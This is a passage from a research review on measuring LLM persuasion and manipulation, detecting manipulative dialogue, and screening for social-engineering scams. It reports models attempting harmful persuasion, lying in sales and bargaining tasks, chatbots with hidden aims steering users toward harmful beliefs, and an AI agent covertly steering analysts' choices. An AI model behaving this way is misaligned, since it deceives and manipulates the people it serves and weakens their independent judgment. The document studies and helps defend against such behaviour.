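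On the 100 most harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade in 59 cases. When Kowal and colleagues asked it to help *carry out* the same acts, it refused every time, so its safeguards covered direct help much better than persuasion. After the researchers told the developers, preliminary tests of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found almost no attempts on these topics. The test measures willingness to persuade rather than "propensity", the researchers' term, because its instructions explicitly ask for persuasion.

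The study also checked its judge model unusually carefully. The judge's labels matched the majority view of three researchers in 84% of messages, in a sample that left out obvious refusals and included many hard cases. When five judge models labelled the same conversations on the most harmful topics, their estimates of how often GPT-4o tried to persuade ranged from 56% to 65%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the persuadee, the range was 57% to 74%. All of these estimates support the claim that GPT-4o usually tried, but a five-point difference between two models could come entirely from the choice of judge.

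Judge models are much worse at grading how hard a message tries to persuade. The researchers asked GPT-4o to argue at a random intensity and asked the judge to guess that intensity. On a hundred-point scale, the judge was exactly right about 2% of the time and chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often. GPT-4o probably could not produce a hundred distinct intensities either, so the errors may not all come from the judge.

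### Persuasion that nobody asked for

To measure a model's tendency to persuade, an evaluator has to avoid asking it to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user asks one of five models an everyday question about marketing, politics, mental health or how something works. The questions came from popular Reddit posts. A judge model checked for 40 persuasive techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies (99.96%), compared with 63.4% of 372 human comments on the same posts.

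Those figures are less alarming than they sound because the list of techniques is very broad. The most common technique, logical appeal, appeared in 69% of the models' replies, but a helpful answer to a factual question will usually contain some reasoning. A long reply is also more likely to contain at least one technique. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message is persuasive.

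Their comparison with models instructed to be persuasive is more informative. Under those instructions, framing (presenting information in a way that favours one view) became 18 percentage points more common, and encouragement to reflect fell by about as much, to 3.7% of replies. If a model without such instructions showed the same pattern on a particular subject, that would be better evidence of a tendency to persuade than a count of techniques.

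*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tests whether some models are generally more manipulative than others. Six models performed tasks such as selling a product with known defects, dividing a resource and arguing the false side of a debate. The researchers varied how much manipulation would help, what the model stood to gain, and whether its instructions forbade manipulation, permitted it or did not mention it.

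When the instructions permitted manipulation, the models' rankings in five of the tasks had an average correlation of 0.055. The model that ranked most manipulative in the debates was the least manipulative as a seller. With only six models, however, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.45 if the true value is zero, so a moderate correlation between two tasks could easily go undetected.

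The sales score is the share of a model's answers that are false or misleading, while the debate score is based on whether the model shifted the beliefs of simulated jurors. The first reflects willingness to mislead and the second mainly reflects ability to persuade, so a weak correlation between them doesn't prove that models lack a general tendency to manipulate.

The conditions that affected deception also differed between tasks. Sellers misled buyers more when the product was bad. In the bargaining task, most models almost stopped lying once a penalty made it unprofitable, but Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. A test that varies only one condition could therefore miss the one that affects deception in that task.

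### How closely simulated listeners resemble people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models acting as persuadees with people who had posted opinions online and then confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. The strongest signs of a persuasive reply were the same for both. But people responded more to new content, assertive language and emotional appeals, while the models responded more to credibility, formatting and closeness to the original topic. People's stronger response to new content is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that persuasive replies on ChangeMyView used proportionally fewer of the poster's content words.

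Such biases can change the ranking of persuaders because they affect some more than others. A listener that overvalues credibility, for example, will favour a model that cites many sources over one that tells moving stories. The form of the instructions also matters, as all the models became harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as outside observers instead of playing the poster.

Simulated listeners also update their beliefs differently from people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed from turn to turn and scored simulated listeners on how closely they matched that record. Ordinary prompted models scored 64, compared with 80 for a human reference. A listener that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates it after each message scored 81.

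Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, suggest one reason for the gap. Without special instructions, large models update their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, while people depart from it in various ways. One model of these departures adds two exponents to the rule:

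new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds)^α.

Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant is guilty (odds of 1 to 4), then hears testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Under Bayes' rule, both exponents are 1, so the new odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, or a 50% chance. If the juror underreacts to evidence, with β = 0.5, the new odds are 4^0.5 × 1/4 = 1/2, or a 33% chance.

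Large models could approximate such rules when the researchers included them in the instructions, so an evaluator can test a persuader on stubborn and gullible listeners as well as rational ones. But a simulated listener that follows a formula accurately is realistic only if the formula and its exponents describe real people.

Varying the personas matters because an average can hide opposite results. In the Reduce Meat test, Dementaviciute and colleagues used one persona that was easy to persuade and one that was hard. The two rankings of the fifteen models had a correlation of −0.30, so models that ranked higher with one persona tended to rank lower with the other.

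Judge models have been easier to check than simulated persuadees. In the Rationale test, GPT-4o agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts on which text was more persuasive. Those verdicts record only which text seemed more persuasive, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Of the nine tests that used a judge model, only this one had published human verdicts to compare with.

### What to report with a persuasion score

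Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question, and reporting refusals and general capability alongside the results. A reader who wants to interpret a score needs to know:

- **The task and the exact instructions.** These should make clear whether the model had orders to persuade, permission to manipulate or neither.
- **What counts as success.** In MakeMePay, for instance, the number of payments and the amount of money can point in opposite directions.
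- **How often the model declined, and how the score treats those cases.** Indirect refusals, such as correcting a falsehood instead of defending it, belong in this count.
- **The version of the model, and whether it had finished safety training.** Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released weeks apart, attempts to persuade people to commit violence fell by about 50 percentage points.
- **Who played the listener and the judge, and with what instructions.** In Benign Request, the persuadee accepted almost every request until the researchers told it to resist. A second listener and a second judge show how far the result depends on such choices.
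- **How repeatable the score is.** This requires the number of attempts and a measure of reliability.
- **How strongly the ranking follows general capability.** Without this, a more capable model may look like a specially persuasive one.
- **Any comparison with people.** If there is none, the score describes one model's effect on another.

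## Detecting manipulation in a conversation

A test such as MakeMePay records whether the listener paid, but someone who wants to flag manipulative conversations on a messaging platform usually has only the words. They need a *detector*, a program that labels a message or conversation as manipulative or not. To build one, researchers choose a definition of manipulation, collect dialogues, have people label them, train or instruct a model to reproduce the labels, and test it on different dialogues.

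### From film scripts to labels

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) follows these steps with film dialogue. It defines mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. This definition is much broader than hidden influence that exploits a weakness or false belief and, taken literally, covers an employee who openly argues for a raise. The paper's list of eleven techniques also includes intimidation and "brandishing anger", which are usually open pressure.

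The dialogues come from the same 617 films in which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee studied accommodation. Most film dialogue is not manipulative, so the team had to search for likely cases. They searched for 175 phrases typical of manipulation, such as "nobody cares about me". They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to flag manipulative dialogues, but when they checked 1,378 of these by hand, only 464 were manipulative. They then used the corrected labels to train a smaller model to filter the dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged.

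The search saved a great deal of labelling, but it left out manipulation that contains none of the phrases and that GPT-4 overlooked. It also left out most ordinary talk that nobody would suspect of being manipulative.

Seventeen students labelled the candidate dialogues, with three students labelling each one. They recorded whether the dialogue contained manipulation, which techniques the manipulator used, whether there was a victim, and which of five vulnerabilities, such as naivety or low self-esteem, the manipulator targeted. After quality checks, 4,000 dialogues remained.

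The usual measure of agreement between annotators is *kappa*, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa for whether a dialogue was manipulative was 0.596, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. All three annotators agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, which implies that two annotators agreed about 82% of the time on average. Chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement, and (0.82 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55) is 0.60, close to the published kappa.

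The annotators agreed less about the technique used and the vulnerability exploited than about whether a dialogue was manipulative. They were unanimous on whether it was manipulative for 2,915 dialogues, 69% of which they labeled manipulative. At least two annotators named the same technique in 60% of the 2,915, and the same vulnerability in only 21%. The exploited vulnerability is central to most definitions of manipulation, but the dataset has the fewest labels for it.

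### Accuracy and false alarms

The table below shows how several detectors performed on 583 unanimous dialogues set aside for testing. *Precision* is the share of flagged dialogues that are manipulative, and *recall* is the share of manipulative dialogues that the detector flags. The last column is derived from the published scores.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Non-manipulative dialogues wrongly flagged |
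|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "manipulative" every time | 69% | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions only | 79% | 68% | 66% | about 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with three examples | 80% | 79% | 72% | about 43% |
| Llama 2 13B, instructions only | 69% | 99.7% | 70% | about 97% |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on MentalManip | 83% | 84% | 77% | about 38% |
| RoBERTa, a smaller model, trained on MentalManip | 79% | 90% | 77% | about 54% |

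When prompted without examples, GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate than a program that labels every dialogue manipulative. Even the best of the trained detectors wrongly flagged more than a third of the non-manipulative dialogues. Its precision was as high as 83% only because more than two thirds of the test dialogues were manipulative. In ordinary conversation, where manipulation is much rarer, most of its warnings would be false.

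These are also the easy cases, because the annotators were unanimous. When Wang and colleagues used all 4,000 dialogues and labeled each one by majority vote, the best accuracy fell to 75%, while always answering "manipulative" would have scored 72%. Dropping disputed dialogues before testing can therefore make a detector look considerably more useful than it would be in practice.

These models are all old, and current ones would probably score higher. But a better model can't fix wrong labels or answer a question when the text lacks the necessary information.

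### Why detectors go wrong

Some of the errors come from tone. GPT-4 tended to label non-manipulative dialogues as manipulative if they contained profanity or other abuse. Training Llama 2 on seven existing datasets of toxic speech and mental distress barely helped. According to an emotion classifier, joy and anger were the most common emotions in both manipulative and non-manipulative dialogues, so tone is a poor guide. A detector that relies on hostility would miss manipulation through flattery and flag friends who swear. To test for this, researchers could rewrite harmless dialogues in an angry tone and manipulative ones in a kind tone, then see whether the labels change.

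The models were even worse at identifying which manipulation techniques were used. When GPT-4 Turbo labelled someone as playing the victim, the annotators had given the same label only 6% of the time. The text often doesn't show whether someone who complains of being hurt is being manipulative or is really hurt.

That problem affects the human labels too. The definition requires that the manipulator benefit, but annotators had to guess what each character wanted from an average of 6.5 remarks between "Person1" and "Person2", without the rest of the plot. One careful annotator can read "I only want what's best for you" as concern while another reads it as control. A majority vote then produces a single label that hides the disagreement. Keeping all three votes would at least let a detector learn which cases divide people.

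Manipulation may be easier to detect in fiction than in real life, because a screenwriter usually needs the audience to notice it, even if the victim doesn't, while a competent manipulator tries to hide it from everyone. High accuracy on film dialogue could therefore overstate how well a detector would work on real attempts.

### Courtrooms, television and chatbots

Later datasets are mostly attempts to get closer to real conversation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduces MultiManip, which uses reality television and includes conversations among several people. In such conversations, one person may flatter a target while another isolates them, and a detector that analyzes each pair of speakers separately could miss the combination. The dataset is balanced between manipulative and non-manipulative dialogues but has only 220 in total. The speakers are real people, but they know they are on camera,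 and producers choose which scenes to broadcast.

*Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) describes ReaMent, a collection of 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including interviews, group discussions and everyday activities. The speakers hesitate, interrupt one another and leave sentences unfinished, which is rare in film dialogue. But the paper keeps MentalManip's broad definition of manipulation, so the meaning of the label is still a problem even with more natural speech.

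LegalCon contains about a thousand courtroom dialogues with real stakes, but the courtroom setting changes what counts as manipulation. Everyone in court expects a lawyer to ask a hostile witness leading questions, and the other side can object to them. A partner who asks the same questions at home might be trying to plant a false memory. A detector trained in one setting therefore needs new labels, as well as new vocabulary, before anyone uses it in the other.

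Chatbot dialogues avoid the problem of intent, because researchers know what they told the chatbot to do. The ChatbotManip dataset has 553 conversations written by language models. Shen and colleagues, who review it, note that manipulation often appeared even when the chatbot's instructions seemed benign. The instructions are therefore good evidence of the aim the chatbot was given, but an imperfect label for whether what it wrote was manipulative.

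### Scoring manipulation turn by turn

A single label for a conversation also hides how a manipulation attempt develops. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had thirteen language models advise a simulated user over four turns in each of 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a financial product or coping with a personal crisis. The advising model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and wrote out its private reasoning before each reply. GPT-4o played the user and also acted as the judge, reading both the reasoning and the replies to score fifteen strategies from 0 to 10.

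Early on, models tended to blur definitions and echo the user's mistaken views. False information and invented authority were most common in the middle, while emotional blackmail and encouragement to depend on the AI tended to come later. If real manipulation follows a similar course, a detector that reads only the opening messages will miss the most coercive part. But the conversations lasted only four turns, and the order may partly reflect how GPT-4o simulates a user.

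Two strategies never appeared in 13,000 conversations: flatly denying facts that the user had described, and continuing to defend a claim after the user had exposed an error in it. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses such crude tactics. Alternatively, the simulated user may have seldom created the opportunity, since the second strategy requires the user to point out an error first.

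Reading a model's private reasoning helps to establish intent, and an AI company can do this with its own models. But in this study it may have made the judge too quick to flag manipulation. The judge's instructions are to find as many strategies as possible and not to give a zero lightly. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell, but its scores for "strategic sandbagging" (pretending to be neutral) rose. Yue and colleagues think this may reflect more cautious wording, in which case the judge was scoring real neutrality as pretence.

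To check the judge, fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations. Some of them used a far wider range of scores than the judge did, so the researchers put everyone's scores on a common scale before comparing them. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones was 0.459. This is clearly above zero, but the judge's scores account for only about 21% of the variation in the human ones, which is too little to judge whether one particular conversation is more manipulative than another.

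The study also reports that stronger manipulation went with less resistance from the simulated user, with a correlation of −0.89. This is weak evidence about how people respond, because the same judge produced both scores in a single answer. Lower resistance was also partly built into the experiment, since the simulated user's instructions gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the AI targeted its weaknesses.

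### Comparing the labels with changes of belief

To learn whether manipulative talk changes people's beliefs, researchers have to measure those beliefs. Shen and colleagues did so in a study called PUPPET, released in March 2026. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to ask GPT-4o for everyday advice about careers, money, privacy, health or relationships. Before and after a conversation of five to ten turns, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For example, someone who asked whether to start investing might rate the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

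Participants were randomly assigned to one of six versions of the chatbot. Four versions had a hidden aim and a choice of manipulative tactics, such as guilt, false scarcity or appeals to authority. Two of these had a harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on the AI, and two had a prosocial aim, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The remaining two versions gave balanced advice. In each pair, one version used the participant's personal profile and the other did not.

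Participants whose chatbot had a hidden harmful aim had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief. Across all six versions, ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other. In a smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, the average was 15.8.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions taken from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion. The table shows how closely each score followed the size of the participant's belief shift, regardless of direction.

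| What GPT-4o scored | Scale | Correlation with size of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | Yes or no | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 1 to 5 | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | 1 to 5 | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 1 to 5 | 0.018 |
| Lying | Three levels | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, with the courtroom instructions | Yes or no | 0.039 |
| Manipulation, with the MentalManip instructions | Yes or no | −0.022 |

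Only the persuasiveness rating had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the shifts, and it accounts for less than 2% of the variation. With 1,035 conversations, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.06, so the study would probably have found even a fairly weak link between the manipulation labels and the shifts.

Shen and colleagues conclude that a conversation "can be linguistically manipulative without producing measurable belief shift". They add that subtle steering can change beliefs substantially without triggering a detector. In their view, existing judges classify language rather than predict behaviour, and the result does not mean that the judges fail at their intended task.

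Even a perfect detector of manipulation could show a low correlation with how far people's opinions shift. Balanced advice can also change people's minds, because they learn something or think harder about the question. If it moved them about as far as the manipulative advice did, a detector that identified every manipulative conversation correctly would still have a correlation near zero with the size of the shift. Measuring size without direction adds to the problem, since someone who moves 20 points away from the chatbot's aim counts the same as someone who moves 20 points towards it. A useful benchmark would be the correlation between the shifts and the version of the chatbot each person had, because no detector of hidden aims could be expected to do much better.

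The study also tested GPT-4o following other teams' instructions rather than detectors trained on labelled dialogues. A trained detector might label the conversations more accurately, but more accurate labels might not predict the shifts any better.

People found it hard to label these conversations too. Two trained annotators chose the same tactic for 55% of 98 turns, with an agreement score of 0.47 on a scale similar to kappa. They agreed much more, at 0.80, on how strongly the chatbot pursued its hidden aim, though they rated only 17 conversations. Asking whether a speaker pursued a particular aim may get more consistent answers than asking whether the speaker was manipulative.

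### Predicting the belief shift

Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each participant's second rating directly. The models saw the statement, the first rating and the whole conversation. In the table, the root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large mistakes, while the average error weights every point of error equally. The last row shows the error from predicting that nobody's rating would change, which follows from the spread of the actual shifts.

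| Predictor | Correlation with actual shift | Root-mean-square error (points) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Predicting no change for anyone | None | about 22.5 | 15.7 |

The correlations look much better than those of the manipulation labels, but GPT-4o's predictions were still off by an average of 14.3 points, only 1.4 points better than predicting no change. Llama and Gemini were slightly worse than predicting no change, partly because they overestimated how far people would move towards the statement.

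The first rating may also explain much of the correlation. High ratings have little room to rise, and a person who happened to answer too high the first time will tend to answer lower the second. If the two sets of ratings are equally spread out and have a correlation of ρ, then

correlation between first rating and shift = −√((1 − ρ)/2).

With ρ = 0.73, a plausible value for ratings taken before and after a conversation, this correlation is −0.37. A rule that ignores the conversation and predicts that high ratings will fall and low ones will rise would reach a correlation of 0.37, almost as high as DeepSeek's. The manipulation detectors were not given the first rating, and the study compared their output with the size of the shift instead of its direction, so the two sets of correlations are not directly comparable. To find out what the models learn from the conversation, researchers should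 check how much they add to a prediction based on the first rating alone.

Like the probes that Jaipersaud and colleagues trained, the models may be detecting the participant's reaction instead of what caused it. Hiding the participant's replies would show how well the models do with the persuader's text alone. A company screening messages before sending them would need a model that works without replies, but someone auditing past conversations could reasonably use both sides.

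Adding the participants' profiles, including personality scores and moral values, made little consistent difference. GPT-4o's correlation changed from 0.460 to 0.453, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.384 to 0.424. Predictions were generally least accurate when a personalised chatbot had a prosocial aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. GPT-4o's highest correlation, 0.54, was for personalised chatbots with harmful aims. Shen and colleagues suggest that the effect of a strategy is easier to predict when the strategy is more obvious, which would make subtle cases harder to catch.

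### Attempts and effects as separate targets

A detector that flags a fraudster's call is right even if the target hangs up, because the caller still attempted fraud. A detector is also right to flag the manipulative cues in Akbulut and colleagues' conversations about public policy, even though those cues had no detectable effect.

Whether to detect attempts at manipulation or measure its effects depends on how the results will be used. A platform that removes manipulative accounts needs to recognise attempts, preferably before they succeed, and should test its detector against careful labels of the speaker's intent. A regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot distorts people's decisions needs to measure effects, and counting tactics is not a substitute. Measuring harm by the number of flagged messages would overstate the danger from clumsy manipulators and understate it from effective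 ones.

### Hidden aims with little to detect

Two experiments from 2026 show how large an effect manipulation can have even when the text contains few signs of it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in September. The 233 participants considered decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after consulting an AI adviser that was neutral, secretly promoted a worse option, or secretly promoted one using established influence tactics.

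The two advisers with hidden aims multiplied participants' odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. If 20% of people would otherwise prefer one, multiplying the odds by five raises that to 56%. The largest shift was 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Even so, between 76% and 87% of participants called these advisers helpful.

According to Shen and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the study, the hidden aim alone was nearly as effective as the aim combined with tactics. If so, a detector that looks for tactics would miss much of the harm. Some of the worse options also had faults that might not be apparent from the wording of the advice, such as the product not existing. To catch these faults, a detector would have to check the advice against facts about the products.

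*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case in which the AI told no lies. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs programs. They had to estimate whether an advisory scheme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and recommend whether to expand or end the scheme. This involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

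For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent's hidden instructions told it to make an honest case, to leave the data alone, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. An analyst was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

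*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports an exploratory analysis in which the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The direct effect of the agent's lean on the final recommendation was around 20 percentage points and not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 50 people. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. This hardly weakens a result as large as 72 points, but it is another reason for caution about the smaller ones.

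It is debatable whether this was manipulation. The agent hid that a coin flip had determined its position, and the analysts may have trusted it because they assumed its preference reflected the evidence. But each of its arguments was honest, and both options were reasonable. An analyst with no strong view may not have made a mistake by accepting a sensible suggestion from the agent writing the code. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

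A detector applied to one of these conversations would find only the kind of reasons a competent colleague would give. Asking the analysts would not have revealed much either. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The researchers detected the influence by randomising the agent's preferences and comparing many analysts. A company could measure how far its own staff defer to an AI agent in the same way, by giving some of them an agent that favours one reasonable option and others an agent that favours the alternative.

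## Detecting social engineering in chats and calls

A social engineer needs someone to do a specific thing, such as send money, read out a code or reset a password, whereas the AI agent that steered the analysts only needed them to prefer one reasonable option to another. The social engineer nearly always has to ask for that action, so a detector can look for the request. People will agree that the woman who phoned Sam asked for a new password, even if they disagree about whether she was exploiting his helpfulness.

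The request shows which conversations could cause a loss and when someone should check who is asking. It doesn't prove fraud, because the real Dana would ask for the same thing.

### Finding the request

*Detecting Asks in Social Engineering Attacks* (Dorr, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that finds requests, or "asks", in emails. It separates asks to *give* something, such as money or information, from asks to *perform* an action, such as clicking a link. It also looks for *framing*, what the reader supposedly stands to lose or gain. In Sam's call, "reset my password" would be an ask to perform an action, and "nobody will get paid on time" would be a threatened loss.

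The program follows rules and needs no training data:

1. Find the main verb of each clause.
2. Rule out past and "-ing" forms as asks, which removes sentences such as "We sent you this email".
3. Look the verb up in lists of words for performing, giving, losing and gaining.
4. Give an ask more weight if a link or an email address goes with it.
5. Rank the asks and keep the most important.

In 20 emails containing 472 clauses, the program found 30 of the 73 asks and wrongly marked 15 other clauses. Its precision was therefore 67% and its recall 41%. Researchers often combine the two in an *F-score*:

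F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F-score was 0.508 for asks, 0.600 for framing and 0.456 for picking out the most important asks. The score for asks was only 0.072 with word lists from an ordinary thesaurus. Most of the improvement came after the team spent a day adapting a more detailed set of verb lists to suspected scam emails.

These scores may be too high, because a linguist made the answer key by correcting the program's own output and could easily have missed what the program missed. The emails were spam, targeted attacks and test messages, so the results don't show how often the program would react to ordinary mail, which is also full of requests. Dorr and colleagues mainly wanted a chatbot that keeps attackers talking until they reveal who they are, so this limitation mattered less than it would for an alarm.

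### Following the whole conversation

In *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs*, Ai, Kumarage and colleagues (2024) judged requests for personal information in context, because a recruiter may have a good reason to ask for a date of birth but a stranger offering research money probably doesn't. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 1,400 LinkedIn chats in which a supposed recruiter, journalist, funder or academic contacts someone. About half were attacks, and in the rest any requests for personal information had a legitimate purpose. Three people labelled each of 400 chats, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.63.

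ConvoSentinel detects social engineering in three stages. A small model flags every message that asks for sensitive information. A second model compares each flagged message and the turns just before it with similar passages from labelled chats to judge whether the request looks malicious. A larger model then uses the whole chat and the earlier results to classify the chat as malicious or not.

ConvoSentinel scored 0.80 on 360 test chats, the average of its F-scores for attacks and for harmless chats. GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 0.75, or 0.78 when given two examples. The 0.02 gap could easily be due to chance, and ConvoSentinel did worse than GPT-4 Turbo with examples on approaches from recruiters (0.75 against 0.89). ConvoSentinel was more clearly better on cost, because it sent GPT-4 Turbo 61.5% less text.

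In the study's most clear-cut attacks, over 90% of the simulated targets gave away at least some information. This is weak evidence of how people would respond, because the targets' instructions described them as "too gullible and trusting of strangers".

Later systems track more information. SE-OmniGuard, from *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025), also considers what sensitive information has been shared, the target's personality and the attacker's strategy. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) keeps a running summary of the conversation. The summary can include facts that the latest messages might not, for example that a man asking his fiancée for a loan has never met her. Removing the summary lowered recall and delayed detection.

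That system caught every scam in the LoveFraud02 collection, which contains only scams, so a program that always answers "scam" would do equally well. The system's 97.8% accuracy on ConScamBench-278, a benchmark the team compiled, is more informative.

### Real attacks and simulated ones

Recordings of real scam calls are scarce. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) explains that the law restricts who may collect and share them because they are both private conversations and material from crimes. Its Chinese conversations are synthetic, as is the only released part of the older dataset it builds on. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026), which detects phone scams from speech, uses scripted English dialogues read by synthetic voices. These dialogues lack the interruptions, background noise and bad connections of real calls.

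*Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (2025) uses 219 authentic transcripts of Korean scam calls, most of them from the country's financial regulator. The harmless conversations come from other collections, so a detector could learn to recognise the collection instead of the fraud. Some of these conversations concern finance and insurance, which stops the detector from treating every mention of a bank as suspicious. The researchers also wrote harmless transcripts that a detector would be likely to flag, which makes the test harder and more useful.

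Victims' reports are another source of data. For *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 11,573 conversations from 177,989 reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. The scams are real, but the wording is often the victim's summary. Victims also write knowing that it was a scam, so they may emphasise warning signs that were hard to notice at the time.

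### When most alarms are false

Suppose a company screens 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. It raises 90 true alarms and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false ones, so only 90 of 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

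In general,

share of alarms that are right = (recall × attack rate) / (recall × attack rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − attack rate)).

For at least half of the alarms to be right here, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than about 0.09%. Even a detector that raised no false alarms would have to be tested on about 3,300 ordinary conversations to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. A benchmark of 278 conversations is too small for this.

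The company could send every alarm to a second check, or it could run the detector only when someone asks for money or access. In the table, the second check also catches 90% of the attacks sent to it. The last two rows assume that 2,000 conversations reach such a request, including 90 of the attacks. In the other ten attacks, the target hangs up before the request.

| Procedure | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
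|---|---|---|---|
| One detector on every conversation | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Second check that wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Second check that wrongly confirms 50% of false alarms | 81 | 2,498 | 3% |
| Detector only at a request for money or access | 81 | 96 | 46% |
| The same, if it wrongly flags 15% of harmless requests | 81 | 287 | 22% |

A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Another language model reading the same transcript will probably flag many of the same innocent calls, as in the third row. Phoning the employee back on the number in the staff directory, as Ruth proposed, uses information that the caller doesn't control.

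Waiting for the request helps because it excludes most harmless conversations and hardly any attacks that matter. The harmless conversations that remain look more like fraud, however, so the false-alarm rate is likely to rise. A company could also drop the detector and phone back all 2,000 people, which would catch the nine attacks the detector misses but would require about 1,800 more calls.

False alarms also reduce privacy. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* recommends that a person or a set policy review each warning, rather than letting the system block calls automatically. In this example, people reviewing the first detector's alarms would read 4,995 innocent conversations to find 90 attacks. A warning that appears only on the user's screen avoids this, but people may learn to ignore warnings that are wrong 98% of the time.

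*AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) tries to protect privacy during training through *federated learning*, in which each device trains the model on its own conversations and shares only the changes to the model. Federated learning doesn't determine where a detector processes new conversations. The best ready-made model in the paper's tests missed 4.5% of scams on one dataset.

### Warning people early enough

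Waiting until an attacker asks for information leaves little time to act. When ConvoSentinel saw only the first five messages, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.74, which seems a small loss for an early warning. But the simulated attackers usually started asking for information early, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would detect attackers who wait longer.

Sun and colleagues tested early warning on scams that take longer. After each turn, a model estimated whether the scammer was about to ask for money, information or something else of value. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a turn close to the request gets a higher risk score than an earlier turn. BERT, a small language model from 2018 that the researchers trained on the reports, reached 83%. A rule that only counted turns reached 78%. Four much larger models, none of them a leading model today, reached 63% to 70%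 without such training.

The researchers then set each method to a false-alarm rate of 10% and measured how many turns ahead it gave its first warning. The lead was 1.5 turns for BERT, 1.8 for the turn-counting rule and 2.0 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Every conversation in the test is a scam, so a "false alarm" here is a warning that comes too soon in a real scam, which wouldn't harm the victim. The 10% rate therefore doesn't show how often these methods would interrupt an ordinary chat.

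A bank or shop can also look for signs of a scam in what customers tell its staff. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) does this with a system called EARS, which usually identifies the type of scam within one or two turns of the first evidence. EARS becomes more accurate as the customer says more. This approach avoids monitoring people's private chats, but it can only help those who contact the company before they pay.

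### Scams that begin as friendship

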